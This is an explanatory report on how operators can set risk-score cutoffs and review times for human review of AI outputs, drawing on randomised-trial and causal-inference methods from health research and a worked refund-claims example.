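# Setting cutoffs and review times for human review of AI outputs: what randomised trials can show and past records cannot

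## What a review cutoff and a review time decide

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks some of what an AI system produces. Checking everything is usually too slow or too expensive, so operators need a way to choose what to check. Commonly, software computes a number for each output, called the risk score, and sends the output to a human reviewer if the score reaches a fixed value, called the cutoff. An escalation means sending an output, a conversation or an AI agent's run to a reviewer. The review time is when the system decides whether to escalate, which may be before a reply goes out, after it has gone out, or at some step of a longer task. A review rule consists of a score, a cutoff and a review time.

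Health researchers face a similar problem. A programme might start every patient on a cheap treatment, such as a phone app, and offer a human coach to those who do badly. Someone has to decide how badly a patient must be doing to be offered a coach, and after how many weeks to make that decision. Researchers have designed trials that address this by randomising the cutoff or the decision time. Using these designs for AI review is a proposal. The trials enrolled patients, so their results are not evidence about AI systems or the people who review them.

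### From output to outcome

Content moderation offers a compact example of the whole route. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system in which a large language model labels a post as breaking a policy or not, or returns one of two "inconclusive" codes, for missing evidence or an unclear policy. A much simpler statistical model then estimates the chance that the label is right. It works from signals in the language model's output, such as how much probability the model put on its chosen label and how much confidence it reported. If the estimate reaches the cutoff, the label stands. Otherwise a human moderator decides. (Their score is a chance of being right, so low values lead to review. A risk score runs the other way.)

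The reviewer can approve the output, correct it or block it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends matching the form of the decision to the case, with a yes or no for access to a database, edits for an agent's plan and a written justification for high-risk actions. The operator cares about the outcome that follows, such as whether the customer gets correct advice or whether the new code works without breaking anything.

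Practical guides add other triggers to the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates if the estimated chance of success is below a cutoff, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend unsupervised. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists repeated failure and high-risk actions, such as large refunds. A score can also have two cutoffs. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study a scheme in which software accepts cases above the upper cutoff, rejects cases below the lower one and leaves those in between to people.

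The freedom to choose a review time depends on the kind of system. When a support assistant drafts an answer to a customer's question, for example, the system scores the draft, and the answer either goes out or waits for an employee. There is only one check before the customer receives the answer.

An agent fixing a fault in a company's software may spend several hours reading files, editing code, running tests and deploying the result. A person could review the plan, the first edits, or the finished change just before deployment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting from the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as a deployment or a message to a customer. That is a sensible default, though it doesn't rule out an earlier review.

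Some operators already vary the review time by type of work. IMDA describes Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose agent handles internal IT tickets. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must sign off before the agent acts. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sorted the tickets by scoring each type for severity, reversibility and whether human oversight was feasible. This scoring may well be a good judgement of risk, but it does not measure what review achieves.

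### Four choices from health research

An adaptive intervention is a treatment plan with written rules for changing treatment according to how the person is doing. A tailoring variable is the information the plan uses to decide whether to change treatment. In *Constructing Evidence-Based Tailoring Variables for Adaptive Interventions*, Dziak and Nahum-Shani (2025) divide a tailoring variable into four parts: what to measure, when to measure it, when to act on it, and what cutoff to use.

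Their main example is a programme for reducing cannabis use. Everyone starts with a mobile app. People who seldom open the app count as "nonresponders" and get an offer of coaching, and the researchers judge the programme by outcomes at week 10. Each part has a counterpart in AI review:

| Part | Cannabis programme | Support assistant | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | App uses per week | Risk score of the draft | Risk score of the work so far |
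| When to measure | Continuously | When the draft is ready | After each step |
| When to act | Week 2 or week 4 | Before release | At an early step, or before deployment |
| Cutoff | Fewer than one use a week, or fewer than two | A score of, say, 0.8 or more | A score, perhaps different at each step |

Raising the cannabis cutoff from one use to two brings more people into coaching, but raising a cutoff on a risk score sends fewer outputs to review.

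In the support assistant, measuring and acting look like a single event because the system scores the draft and routes it at once. In an agent run, they can happen at different times. Software might score every step but decide whether to request a human check only when the agent is about to deploy. A complete review rule therefore includes a review time as well as a cutoff.

The analogy is weakest on persistence. A patient who is doing badly at week 4 is still there at week 6, with a history, and researchers can make another decision about the same person. Health researchers built a whole design on this, the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, which can randomise the same participants more than once. In the typical SMART that d3center's *What is an “embedded tailoring variable”?* describes, the people who do not respond to a first treatment go through a second randomisation,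 between a modest and a vigorous addition to it. ("Sequential" here means randomising at successive decisions, not checking the results repeatedly as they come in; as CADIO's *the SMART is NOT an adaptive trial design* explains, the designers fix the rules and the odds in advance.)

The system can hold or release a single support answer, but there is no later point, such as week 6, at which to decide again, because the next question comes from somebody else. Repeated decisions about the same case arise only in conversations and agent runs, and their pace differs from that in Dziak and Nahum-Shani, who consider only conditions that change over weeks or months, with a few decisions spaced well apart. The smoking study in *Missing data in microrandomized trials* is a closer parallel, with a decision every two hours of the waking day about whether and how to prompt each participant, but an agent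 may take its next step within seconds.

Patients can also react to the rule itself. Dziak and Nahum-Shani point out that someone who gets unnecessary treatment may become overwhelmed or bored, so the cutoff does harm by lowering morale. In AI review, the comparable reaction comes from the reviewer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every agent action to people produces rubber-stamp approvals. This is a vendor's advice, not an experimental result, but if it is right, a lower cutoff changes the quality of review as well as the amount.

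### Predicting errors and deciding what to review

A risk score helps identify outputs that are probably wrong, but the choice of cutoff depends on what review changes and how much it costs.

Under generous assumptions the decision follows almost directly from the prediction. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider a model that can either act on its own answer or pass the case to a human. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *c*<sub>w</sub> the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c*<sub>l</sub> the cost of the human's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>w</sub> on average and escalating costs *c*<sub>l</sub>, so escalation is cheaper when

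*p* < 1 − *c*<sub>l</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>.

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the model should escalate any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. In their moderation experiments, Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review, counted as moderators' paid time, at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, counted as customers lost through undetected errors. With that ratio, the cutoff falls to 36%. A better score would not show which cutoff to use, because the choice depends on these costs.

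The formula works only if *p* is accurate, and often it isn't. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions about loans, hotel bookings and similar matters, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. None of the eight is a current frontier model, so the particular numbers will have dated, but there is still reason to check calibration before relying on the formula.

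It also needs the human to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take the recorded human choice as the correct answer, and Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers outright. Real reviewers miss things. Call the share of wrong outputs sent to reviewers that the reviewers correct the catch rate, *k*, and let *r* be the chance that an output is wrong. Review then pays when

*r* × *k* × *c*<sub>w</sub> > *c*<sub>l</sub>.

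This still ignores the correct outputs that a reviewer makes wrong, which would reduce the benefit of review. *k* may also vary with the score. For example, a refund claim with a well-forged receipt may get a high risk score because of the customer's history and still look fine to the employee who reviews it.

Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to a given case under a given rule, whether or not anyone applied that rule. An output has one potential outcome with review and another without it, and the benefit of review is the difference between them. A risk score helps predict the outcome without review. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) uses potential outcomes to define how handing cases to human experts affects a system's accuracy.

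At least among people, those at highest risk can benefit much less from help than others do. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed two randomised trials of text and email reminders to renew financial aid, covering over 53,000 college students in New York. On average, the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then compared ways of choosing whom to remind if only some students could be reminded. Choosing the students least likely to file, the obvious way to use a prediction, did very poorly. The best policy put students with middling chances of filing first and those with the lowest chances last. For one of the years, the researchers estimate that reminding half the students in a well-chosen order would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

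*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a similar case from unemployment insurance. In a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, the predicted length of a person's claim was generally unrelated to how much the service offered helped them.

Neither result automatically applies to AI review. Risk does limit how much review can help, because a reviewer has almost nothing to fix in an output that is almost certainly right. But the student results show that the benefit can be far below that limit where the risk is highest.

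Choosing the cutoff that classifies the most cases correctly does not avoid this. Dziak and Nahum-Shani object that it treats an unnecessary offer of help and a missed need as equally bad. A broad definition of need makes sense if the help is cheap and works well, even though many people will get help they could have done without. The definition should be strict if the help is expensive, burdensome and only slightly effective.

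A search for the most predictive review time tends to pick a late one, because later measurements are closer to the final outcome and usually predict it better. By then, a patient may have lost interest. In an agent run, errors spread during the wait. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order too much stock or too little. A reviewer at the end would have more evidence but also more damage to undo. Working out how these effects balance from past records requires extra assumptions, which is why Dziak and Nahum-Shani prefer, where feasible, a trial that randomises the cutoff or the time.

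### Ten thousand refund claims

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 refund claims a week for a retailer (the figures are invented). The cutoff for human review is a risk score of 0.8. Employees review every claim that scores 0.8 or more before any money moves, and the system decides the rest itself. Each week 1,000 claims score 0.8 or more, 2,000 score from 0.5 up to 0.8, and 7,000 score below 0.5. An error costs the retailer $40 and a review costs $2. The retailer is considering whether to lower the cutoff to 0.5.

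*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends turning any cutoff into an expected number of cases for human review. Here, lowering the cutoff raises that number from 1,000 to 3,000 a week, and spending on review from $2,000 to $6,000. The additional $4,000 equals the cost of 100 errors, so the lower cutoff saves money if it prevents more than 100 errors a week, or more than one for every 20 newly reviewed claims.

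A score of 0.5 need not mean a 50% chance of error, because the scores may only rank claims from less to more suspicious. If they were probabilities, at least half of the 2,000 claims would be wrong, and perfect reviewers would save at least $40,000 a week for an outlay of $4,000. But if only 160 are wrong, reviewers who catch 75% of the errors would prevent 120 and leave the retailer $800 a week ahead. Reviewers who catch 50% would prevent 80, and the retailer would lose $800. Reviewers with three times as many claims to read may also catch fewer of the errors among the 1,000 they were already checking, so the comparison has to cover all 10,000 claims. The retailer knows its volumes and its two prices, but not how many of the 2,000 claims are wrong or how its reviewers would handle them.

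## What past records must satisfy

The retailer already has a log of past claims, and using it would be cheaper and quicker than running a trial. Whether the retailer can answer the question from the log depends on why some claims were reviewed and others were not.

### The value of a rule

To compare two review rules, an analyst needs a number for each one: the average loss per case if that rule handled every case. This is the value of the rule, and here a lower value is better. Write *S* for a case's risk score, *L*(1) for the loss if a person reviews the case, including the cost of the review, and *L*(0) for the loss if nobody does. With a cutoff *c*, the value is

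*V*(*c*) = E[*L*(1) × 1{*S* ≥ *c*} + *L*(0) × 1{*S* < *c*}],

where E means the average over all cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Most of this cancels when the retailer compares a cutoff of 0.8 with a cutoff of 0.5. Claims that score 0.8 or more get a review under both, and claims below 0.5 get one under neither. If reviewers treat a given claim the same way under both cutoffs, then

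*V*(0.8) − *V*(0.5) = P(0.5 ≤ *S* < 0.8) × E[*L*(0) − *L*(1) | 0.5 ≤ *S* < 0.8].

P(…) is the share of claims in the middle band, here 20%. The bar means "given", so the last factor is the average saving from reviewing a claim in that band.

*Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (Byambadalai, 2022) gives the more general result that the gain from switching rules depends only on the cases the two rules treat differently. This matters if the retailer replaces the score and not just the cutoff. A new score would bring some claims into review and drop others, so the retailer would need to know what review achieves in both groups.

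### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose the retailer knows from a later check of its accounts that 10% of the claims in the middle band are wrong. Suppose also that reviewers spoil 2% of the correct decisions they review, at $40 each. The retailer still doesn't know the catch rate in that band.

If reviewers would catch 75% of the errors, review prevents 0.10 × 0.75 × $40 = $3.00 of losses per claim. Correct decisions that reviewers spoil cost 0.90 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.72, and the reviewer's time costs $2. Review therefore saves a net $0.28 per claim, or $560 a week. If reviewers would catch only 60%, the prevented losses fall to $2.40 and review loses $0.32 per claim, or $640 a week. Review breaks even if reviewers catch 68% of the errors.

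The log is the same in both worlds. With the cutoff at 0.8, nobody has reviewed a claim from the middle band, so the catch rate there has never affected anything the retailer recorded. Reviewers might catch 80% of errors above the cutoff in both worlds. Waiting doesn't help, because each week adds another 2,000 unreviewed claims of the same kind.

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical problems, which come from having too few observations, from identification problems, which would remain with an unlimited number of them. One of his examples of an identification problem is extrapolation, where a researcher predicts an outcome at a value for which there are no observations. Two models can agree wherever there are data and disagree elsewhere, and no test on those data can show which is wrong. The researcher can only argue about which model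 is more plausible, or collect new data where the models differ.

The retailer could argue that reviewers who catch 80% of errors above the cutoff will catch nearly as many below it. This argument is believable for a claim that scores 0.79. It is less convincing at 0.5, because a score that low may mean that the claim lacks the obvious warning signs and any errors in it are harder to see.

### Weighting the recorded cases

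A log is much more useful if the claims in the middle band sometimes got a review. Imagine that software had sent each of them to a reviewer with a 20% chance, by lottery. About 400 of the 2,000 would have had a review. Each reviewed claim can then stand in for five claims, and each unreviewed claim for 1.25. The inverse-probability estimator does this weighting for all the cases in a log:

*V̂*(*c*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1{*A*<sub>i</sub> = *d*<sub>c</sub>(*S*<sub>i</sub>)} × *L*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>.

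The sum runs over the *n* recorded cases. *A*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if case *i* was reviewed and 0 if not, and *d*<sub>c</sub>(*S*<sub>i</sub>) is the action that cutoff *c* would have required for that case. *L*<sub>i</sub> is the recorded loss. *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the action actually taken in case *i*, given the logged information about the case. Cases that were not handled as the cutoff would have required contribute zero to the sum, and the weights on the remaining cases compensate for their absence.

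With a catch rate of 75%, reviewed claims in the middle band cost $3.72 each on average: $2 for the review, $1 for missed errors and $0.72 for spoiled decisions. The weighted total for the lower cutoff is 400 × $3.72 × 5 = $7,440. Unreviewed claims cost $4 each, so the weighted total for the higher cutoff is 1,600 × $4 × 1.25 = $8,000. The difference is the $560 found above, although a real week's figures would vary around it.

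Without a lottery, the analyst has to estimate *p*<sub>i</sub> from the log. *Learning When-to-Treat Policies* (Nie, Brunskill and Wager, 2019) warns that weighting can perform poorly with even mild errors in these probabilities, and that small probabilities make it unstable. For example, a claim that had a 1% chance of the action it got counts 100 times. A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts losses from the recorded information. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, but it still relies on the assumptions below.

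### How AI review breaks the assumptions

Positivity requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action being compared. Software that applies one cutoff without exception violates this condition. In the middle band the chance of review is zero, so the estimator has no reviewed claims to weight. Dziak and Nahum-Shani describe the same problem in the cannabis programme. If coaching went to every participant who used the app less than once a week at week 4, and to no one else, researchers cannot use the data to compare that rule with a cutoff of twice a week, or with a decision at another week.

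The more parts of a rule are undecided, the more the log has to contain. Dziak and Nahum-Shani count 24 possible rules from three definitions of nonresponse, two cutoffs and four decision times. A dataset would need suitable cases for each combination, or researchers would have to assume that the parts do not interact. Regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, avoids this problem only near the cutoff in use.

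Exchangeability requires that, given what the log records, escalated and unescalated cases do not differ in ways that affect the outcome. It fails when people escalate cases because of things the log omits. Suppose employees can choose which claims in the middle band to review, and one week they pick 200 that look odd. Of these, 80 are wrong, compared with 120 of the other 1,800. Review catches 75% of the errors it sees. Without review, the picked claims would have cost $16 each on average. With review they cost $6.48, so review saved $9.52 a claim. But the unreviewed claims cost only $2.67 each, so comparing the two groups makes review appear to lose $3.81 a claim.

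The employees' judgement is also valuable. Reviewing only the claims they picked saves $1,904 a week, before counting the time spent picking them. That is more than three times as much as lowering the cutoff to 0.5 saves. Similarly, a doctor who acts on how a patient looks or sounds may do better than the best rule learned from a perfectly run sequential trial that never recorded those cues (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026, *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*).

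They propose rules that follow the human's own choices up to some point and then switch to an algorithm, which can take those choices into account. These rules include switching immediately and never switching, so the best one does at least as well on average as either. To find it, researchers need to know what the human would have chosen. The trial in their running example randomised 630 patients with chronic lower back pain but did not record what the physicians would have recommended. Asking for the recommendation may not be enough, because people have little reason to think carefully about a choice that an algorithm will override. An operator that used a "would you have escalated this?" button to collect its employees' judgements would have a similar problem.

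Strict software and human discretion tend to produce records with opposite faults. When the score alone decides which cases get reviewed, nothing unrecorded affects the choice, but similar cases never get different treatment. People do treat similar-looking cases differently, but often for reasons missing from the log.

The estimator also requires the loss for every case it counts, including cases that nobody reviewed. So far the retailer has known its error rate, but often it would not. A customer will probably complain if the system refuses a valid claim, but won't report that it paid a false one. If the retailer learns of errors only through complaints and reviews, it will undercount the losses among unreviewed claims and underestimate what review saves.

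This is the problem of selective labels, where correct answers are known only for the cases that someone chose to review. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give the example of a court, which can observe misconduct before trial only if it grants bail. Accuracy figures based on the observed cases may mislead. To measure accuracy exactly, they assume that among people with the same recorded attributes, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to what the outcome is. They also assume that every person's outcome had some chance of being observed.

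Another assumption is that reviews are done the same way at the new volume as they were in the log. If the retailer handles the extra claims by giving reviewers less time for each one, or by bringing in contractors, its reviews are no longer the kind whose results it recorded. Claims above 0.8 then get a different review under each cutoff, so their terms no longer cancel in the value formula. If 300 of those 1,000 claims are wrong, a fall of five percentage points in their catch rate would let through 15 more errors a week. Those errors would cost $600, which is more than the $560 gained in the middle band.

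Reviewing one claim can change the loss on others, and this interference can distort the comparison even if the total workload stays the same. An analyst who writes *L*(1) and *L*(0) assumes that a claim's loss depends only on whether that claim is reviewed. This is called the stable unit treatment value assumption (Molinari, 2020, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*). It can fail in a shared review queue, where a complicated claim may take half an hour and cause the reviewer to rush the next five. It can also fail because someone whose false claim is blocked may submit another with better paperwork.

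Finally, past records come from a particular version of the AI system. After an update, a claim that used to score 0.6 might score 0.8, and the same score might come with a different chance of error. The remaining errors may also be harder for people to spot. A retailer with a good estimate of what review achieved with last year's model may therefore not know what it achieves now.

Randomising which claims get a review deals with only some of this:

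| Assumption | Can the log test it? | Does randomising review case by case secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Yes, by counting reviewed and unreviewed cases at each score | Yes, for the cases included in the lottery |
| Exchangeability | No | Yes |
| Outcomes known for unreviewed cases | Partly: gaps are visible, but undetected errors are not | No, someone still has to find out what happened |
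| Same review at another volume | Only if the volume has varied, and not for reasons that also affect results | No, unless the trial runs at the new volume |
| No interference | Partly, for example by comparing results in long and short queues | No, if the cases share reviewers |
| Stability across model versions | Only once the new version has produced records | No |

The need to assume exchangeability is the main reason to prefer random assignment to a large log of past decisions. Byambadalai notes that researchers cannot test this assumption in observational data and that it is often controversial. An analyst can check that escalated and unescalated claims have similar amounts, product types and customer histories, but these checks cannot rule out unrecorded differences, such as an oddly worded email that made an employee look more closely.

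Measuring how review affects outcomes and measuring the effects of a higher review volume require separate plans. A trial might measure the benefit of review accurately by sending a random 5% of the middle band to review and following every claim to its conclusion. But this would add only 100 reviews a week, while the lower cutoff would add 2,000, so the trial would not show the effects of the full increase.

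### Choosing a review time

To compare review times, an analyst also needs a log that shows the state of the work at every moment when a review could have taken place. For a software agent, the state might include the risk score, the test results and the actions waiting to run. The log must store these whether or not somebody opens the run, because an analyst assessing a rule that reviews risky runs at step 20 needs to know all the runs that looked risky at that step.

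A run's state also complicates the analysis, because earlier reviews affect it and it affects which runs engineers review later. Suppose an early review makes a run less likely to be failing its tests before deployment, and engineers tend to review runs that are failing at that point. Comparing only runs with the same test results before deployment leaves out part of the early review's benefit, because better results were part of it. If the analyst ignores those results, late reviews look harmful because engineers tended to do them on the worst runs.

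James Robins worked on this problem in medicine and occupational health. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) dates his interest to 1982, when he read a paper on the healthy worker survivor effect. (People in good health tend to stay in a job longer, so long exposure to a workplace hazard can look less harmful than it is.) He had also practised medicine and had tried to adjust patients' treatment as their symptoms and laboratory results changed. In 1986 he published a solution, the g-formula. For a rule *d* with two possible review times, it is

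*V*(*d*) = Σ P(*x*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) × E[*L* | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>].

*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the states at the two times, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the actions that the rule requires, given the history so far. *L* is the final loss. The sum covers every combination of states, and each additional possible review time adds one more probability to the formula. The formula calculates, step by step, how the population would have developed under the rule.

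Suppose a company has records of 1,000 agent runs, which engineers could review at two points, after the first edits and before deployment. The company wants to know the value of a rule under which engineers never review early and review before deployment if tests are failing then. Tests failed in 200 runs after the first edits. Engineers gave a randomly chosen half of these an early review and otherwise followed the rule.

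Among the runs with no early review, tests fail before deployment in 60% of those that had failed earlier and in 10% of the rest. The average loss is $300 if tests fail at that point, even with a review, and $50 if they pass. A simple average over the 900 runs with no early review gives a loss of $89. This is too low, because half of the runs that were already failing have dropped out of the group. The g-formula gives

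0.8 × (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $300) + 0.2 × (0.4 × $50 + 0.6 × $300) = $60 + $40 = $100.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer here by counting each of the 100 remaining early failures twice. Both methods need exchangeability and positivity at each possible review time, given the history up to then.

Real runs have far more than two states, so analysts use statistical models to estimate the probabilities in the g-formula. Robins found that using such models could produce an apparent treatment effect where none existed, a problem called the null paradox. He therefore developed other methods, including marginal structural models, which can use inverse-probability weights.

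Nie and colleagues study a narrower problem, in which the decision-maker can act only once and chooses when, such as when to take a patient off a ventilator or when to inspect a restaurant. This fits an agent run with a single review. Positivity is hard to satisfy in long runs. If each step has a 10% chance of review, only about one run in 38,000 completes 100 steps without one, so there is almost no evidence about late review or no review. Nie and colleagues therefore require the chance of treatment (here, review) at each step to be small when there are many steps, though never zero.

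The method estimates the gain from treating now rather than at the next step. The value of treating at step 3 instead of never is the gain from treating at step 3 rather than 4, plus the gain from treating at step 4 rather than 5, and so on to the end. These gains do not depend on the rule being assessed, so an analyst can estimate them once and use them to search a large set of candidate rules.

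Nie and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients. In one simulation, which involved deciding when to stop a treatment based on noisy health readings, it chose better rules than inverse-probability weighting or a standard reinforcement-learning method. In another, with two cancer treatments to choose from, it again beat weighting, but the reinforcement-learning method became competitive in very large samples. An existing doubly robust estimator was slightly more accurate than their method at evaluating a single rule fixed in advance. They also adapted the method for patients who die before treatment starts. Agent runs that finish or crash before the planned review are a similar case.

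None of this is possible if the log contains no reviews. Dziak and Nahum-Shani suggest a cruder approach for health data of that kind. Researchers plot how well the measure predicts the final outcome at each possible decision time, and look for the earliest time after which the curve flattens. The same plot for an agent could show when the risk score stops improving much, which seems useful for choosing which review times to put in a trial. However, there is no agreed way to decide where the curve flattens, and the plot provides no direct evidence about the effect of a review.

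### What worst-case bounds give

An analyst who rejects the assumptions can still work out the best and worst cases for the unknown outcomes. Molinari illustrates this with a problem of Manski's, in which researchers want to know what share of homeless people have a home six months later but cannot find everyone again. Suppose they find 70% of the sample, and half of those have a home. The overall share is then between 35%, if none of the missing people has a home, and 65%, if all of them do. A larger sample would not narrow this range unless the researchers also found a larger proportion of the people in it.

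According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide. Manski applied the idea to treatment effects in 1990. There, the unknown outcome is what would have happened under the treatment a person did not get. In the refund example, it is what reviewers would have done with the middle band.

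The range depends on what the retailer is willing to assume about that band:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Gain from review, per claim | Gain from review, per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$42 to +$38 | −$84,000 to +$76,000 |
| 10% of claims are wrong | −$38 to +$2 | −$76,000 to +$4,000 |
| Reviewers spoil 2% of correct decisions | −$2.72 to +$1.28 | −$5,440 to +$2,560 |
| Reviewers catch 60% to 75% of errors | −$0.32 to +$0.28 | −$640 to +$560 |

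Knowing the error rate halves the width of the range, because it fixes the average cost of an unreviewed claim at $4. At best, reviewers fix every error and introduce none, so a reviewed claim costs only the $2 for their time. At worst, every decision is wrong after review, and the claim costs $42. The log can't rule out the worst case, although nobody expects reviewers to do that badly.

Molinari recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, as the table does, so that readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on. A common assumption is that the treatment never does harm. Here, that means reviewers never spoil a correct decision. Review would then at worst waste $2 a claim, and with a known error rate of 10% the range would run from −$2 to +$2.

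The retailer still has to pick a cutoff. Byambadalai points out that when the data give only a range, the decision-maker must first define what counts as the best rule. One option is to choose the rule with the best guaranteed result, which would keep the cutoff at 0.8 in every row of the table, including the last, where the possible gain and loss are almost equal. A retailer that reviews nothing in the middle band would then keep reviewing nothing there, however promising review looked.

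*Instrumental Variables* (2014) argues against reporting only the range, because two datasets can give the same bounds even when only one contains solid evidence of a benefit for some subgroup. For example, if a pilot had shown that review saves more than it costs on electronics claims, the retailer should report that result alongside the range for the whole band.

Molinari shows that, without further assumptions, the bounds on an average treatment effect always include zero, so no one can tell from the data alone whether a treatment helps or harms. The retailer can conclude slightly more because it knows its prices, and at those prices review cannot pay in a band where fewer than one claim in 20 is wrong. Suppose the check of the accounts found that 3% of the 7,000 claims scoring below 0.5 were wrong. Reviewing them would lose at least $0.80 a claim whatever the catch rate, so the retailer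 could rule out reviewing that band without a trial.

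## Records made under one cutoff or by discretion

Researchers have some methods for analysing logs from software that applied a single cutoff, and others for logs from people who chose what to escalate. The retailer could try both on the question of whether to lower its cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5.

### Just above and just below

The retailer reviews every claim that scores 0.80 but has never reviewed one that scored 0.79, though such claims differ little. Regression discontinuity compares losses just below and just above the cutoff. If losses would otherwise change smoothly with the score, a sudden change at exactly 0.8 is the effect of review.

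The analyst picks a window around the cutoff, say from 0.75 to 0.85, and fits one line to the losses below 0.8 and another to the losses above it, usually giving more weight to claims near the cutoff. Extending both lines to 0.8 gives two predictions for the same score, one without review and one with it. The gap between them estimates the saving from review at the cutoff *c*:

*τ*(*c*) = lim<sub>s↑c</sub> E[*L* | *S* = *s*] − lim<sub>s↓c</sub> E[*L* | *S* = *s*].

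The first term is the average loss as the score approaches the cutoff from below, and the second is the average loss as it approaches from above. A wider window includes more claims but makes the estimate depend more on the lines having the right shape.

Suppose the share of wrong claims falls steadily from 15% at a score of 0.8 to 5% at 0.5. If the scores are evenly spread, the average in the middle band is still 10%. Reviewers catch 75% of errors and spoil 2% of correct decisions. Just below 0.8, an unreviewed claim costs 0.15 × $40 = $6.00. Just above, a reviewed claim costs $4.18, made up of $2 for the review, $1.50 for missed errors and $0.68 for spoiled decisions. Review saves $1.82 a claim at the cutoff. If the retailer applied that figure to all 2,000 claims in the band, it would expect to save $3,640 a week. The true gain is $560 a week, because claims with lower scores contain fewer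 errors to catch.

Often the cutoff isn't followed exactly. Employees might review a few claims at 0.78 and skip a few at 0.82. A *fuzzy* regression discontinuity divides the change in average loss at the cutoff by the change in the share of claims reviewed. If that share rises from 10% to 90% and the average loss falls by $1.46, the saving per review is $1.46/0.8, or about $1.82. This estimate applies to claims whose review depended on which side of the cutoff they fell.

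The method fails if people can steer their cases to one side of the cutoff, for example if fraudsters learn how to score 0.79 when the cutoff is 0.8. Analysts therefore check for a pile-up of cases next to the cutoff, and for jumps there in things that review cannot affect, such as the customer's earlier purchases. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else triggered at the cutoff, such as a warning email.

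### Facebook comments and hospital alerts

Two applications come close to AI review, though neither measured people checking the output of a generative AI system.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments that adult US users posted in English from June to August 2022. Software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one cutoff, and it deleted comments above a higher cutoff and warned their authors. The design was fuzzy because users could also report comments below a cutoff, and other systems could spare comments above it. The researchers took the first comment in each thread, or by each user, that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff, and counted what happened afterwards. "Interventions" in the table are later comments that Facebook hid or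 deleted.

| Effect of deleting a comment on | Estimate (95% interval) | Average just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Later interventions in threads of up to 20 comments | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | 1.5 |
| Later comments in those threads | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | 27.7 |
| Interventions against first-time offenders over 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | 0.23 |
| Comments by first-time offenders over 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | 13 |

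After 28 days, interventions against first-time offenders were still lower, by 0.19 (0.09 to 0.29), but the drop in their commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero. Deletion had no detectable effect in longer threads, and hiding had no detectable effect anywhere. Most comments just below the deletion cutoff were already hidden, so the table compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have a larger effect at a different cutoff from the one Facebook used.

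The short threads also give evidence of interference, because deleting one comment changed how other people behaved. Interventions still fell by 0.88 (0.22 to 1.53) when the researchers left out later comments by the person whose comment was deleted. An analyst who adds up losses comment by comment would miss this effect.

Researchers still use the design. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) uses it to test whether publishing a volunteer's corrective note makes that volunteer more likely to keep writing. X publishes a note once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* uses it to study how an "abnormal" flag on a blood test affects follow-up care. A related study of X, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), compares changes over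 time in corrected and uncorrected accounts and finds no effect like the one on Facebook. Even when the comparison group included only posts whose notes had scored at least 0.35, the estimated change in posting was 0.013 (−0.047 to 0.077). A public correction is milder than a deletion with a warning, so the results need not conflict.

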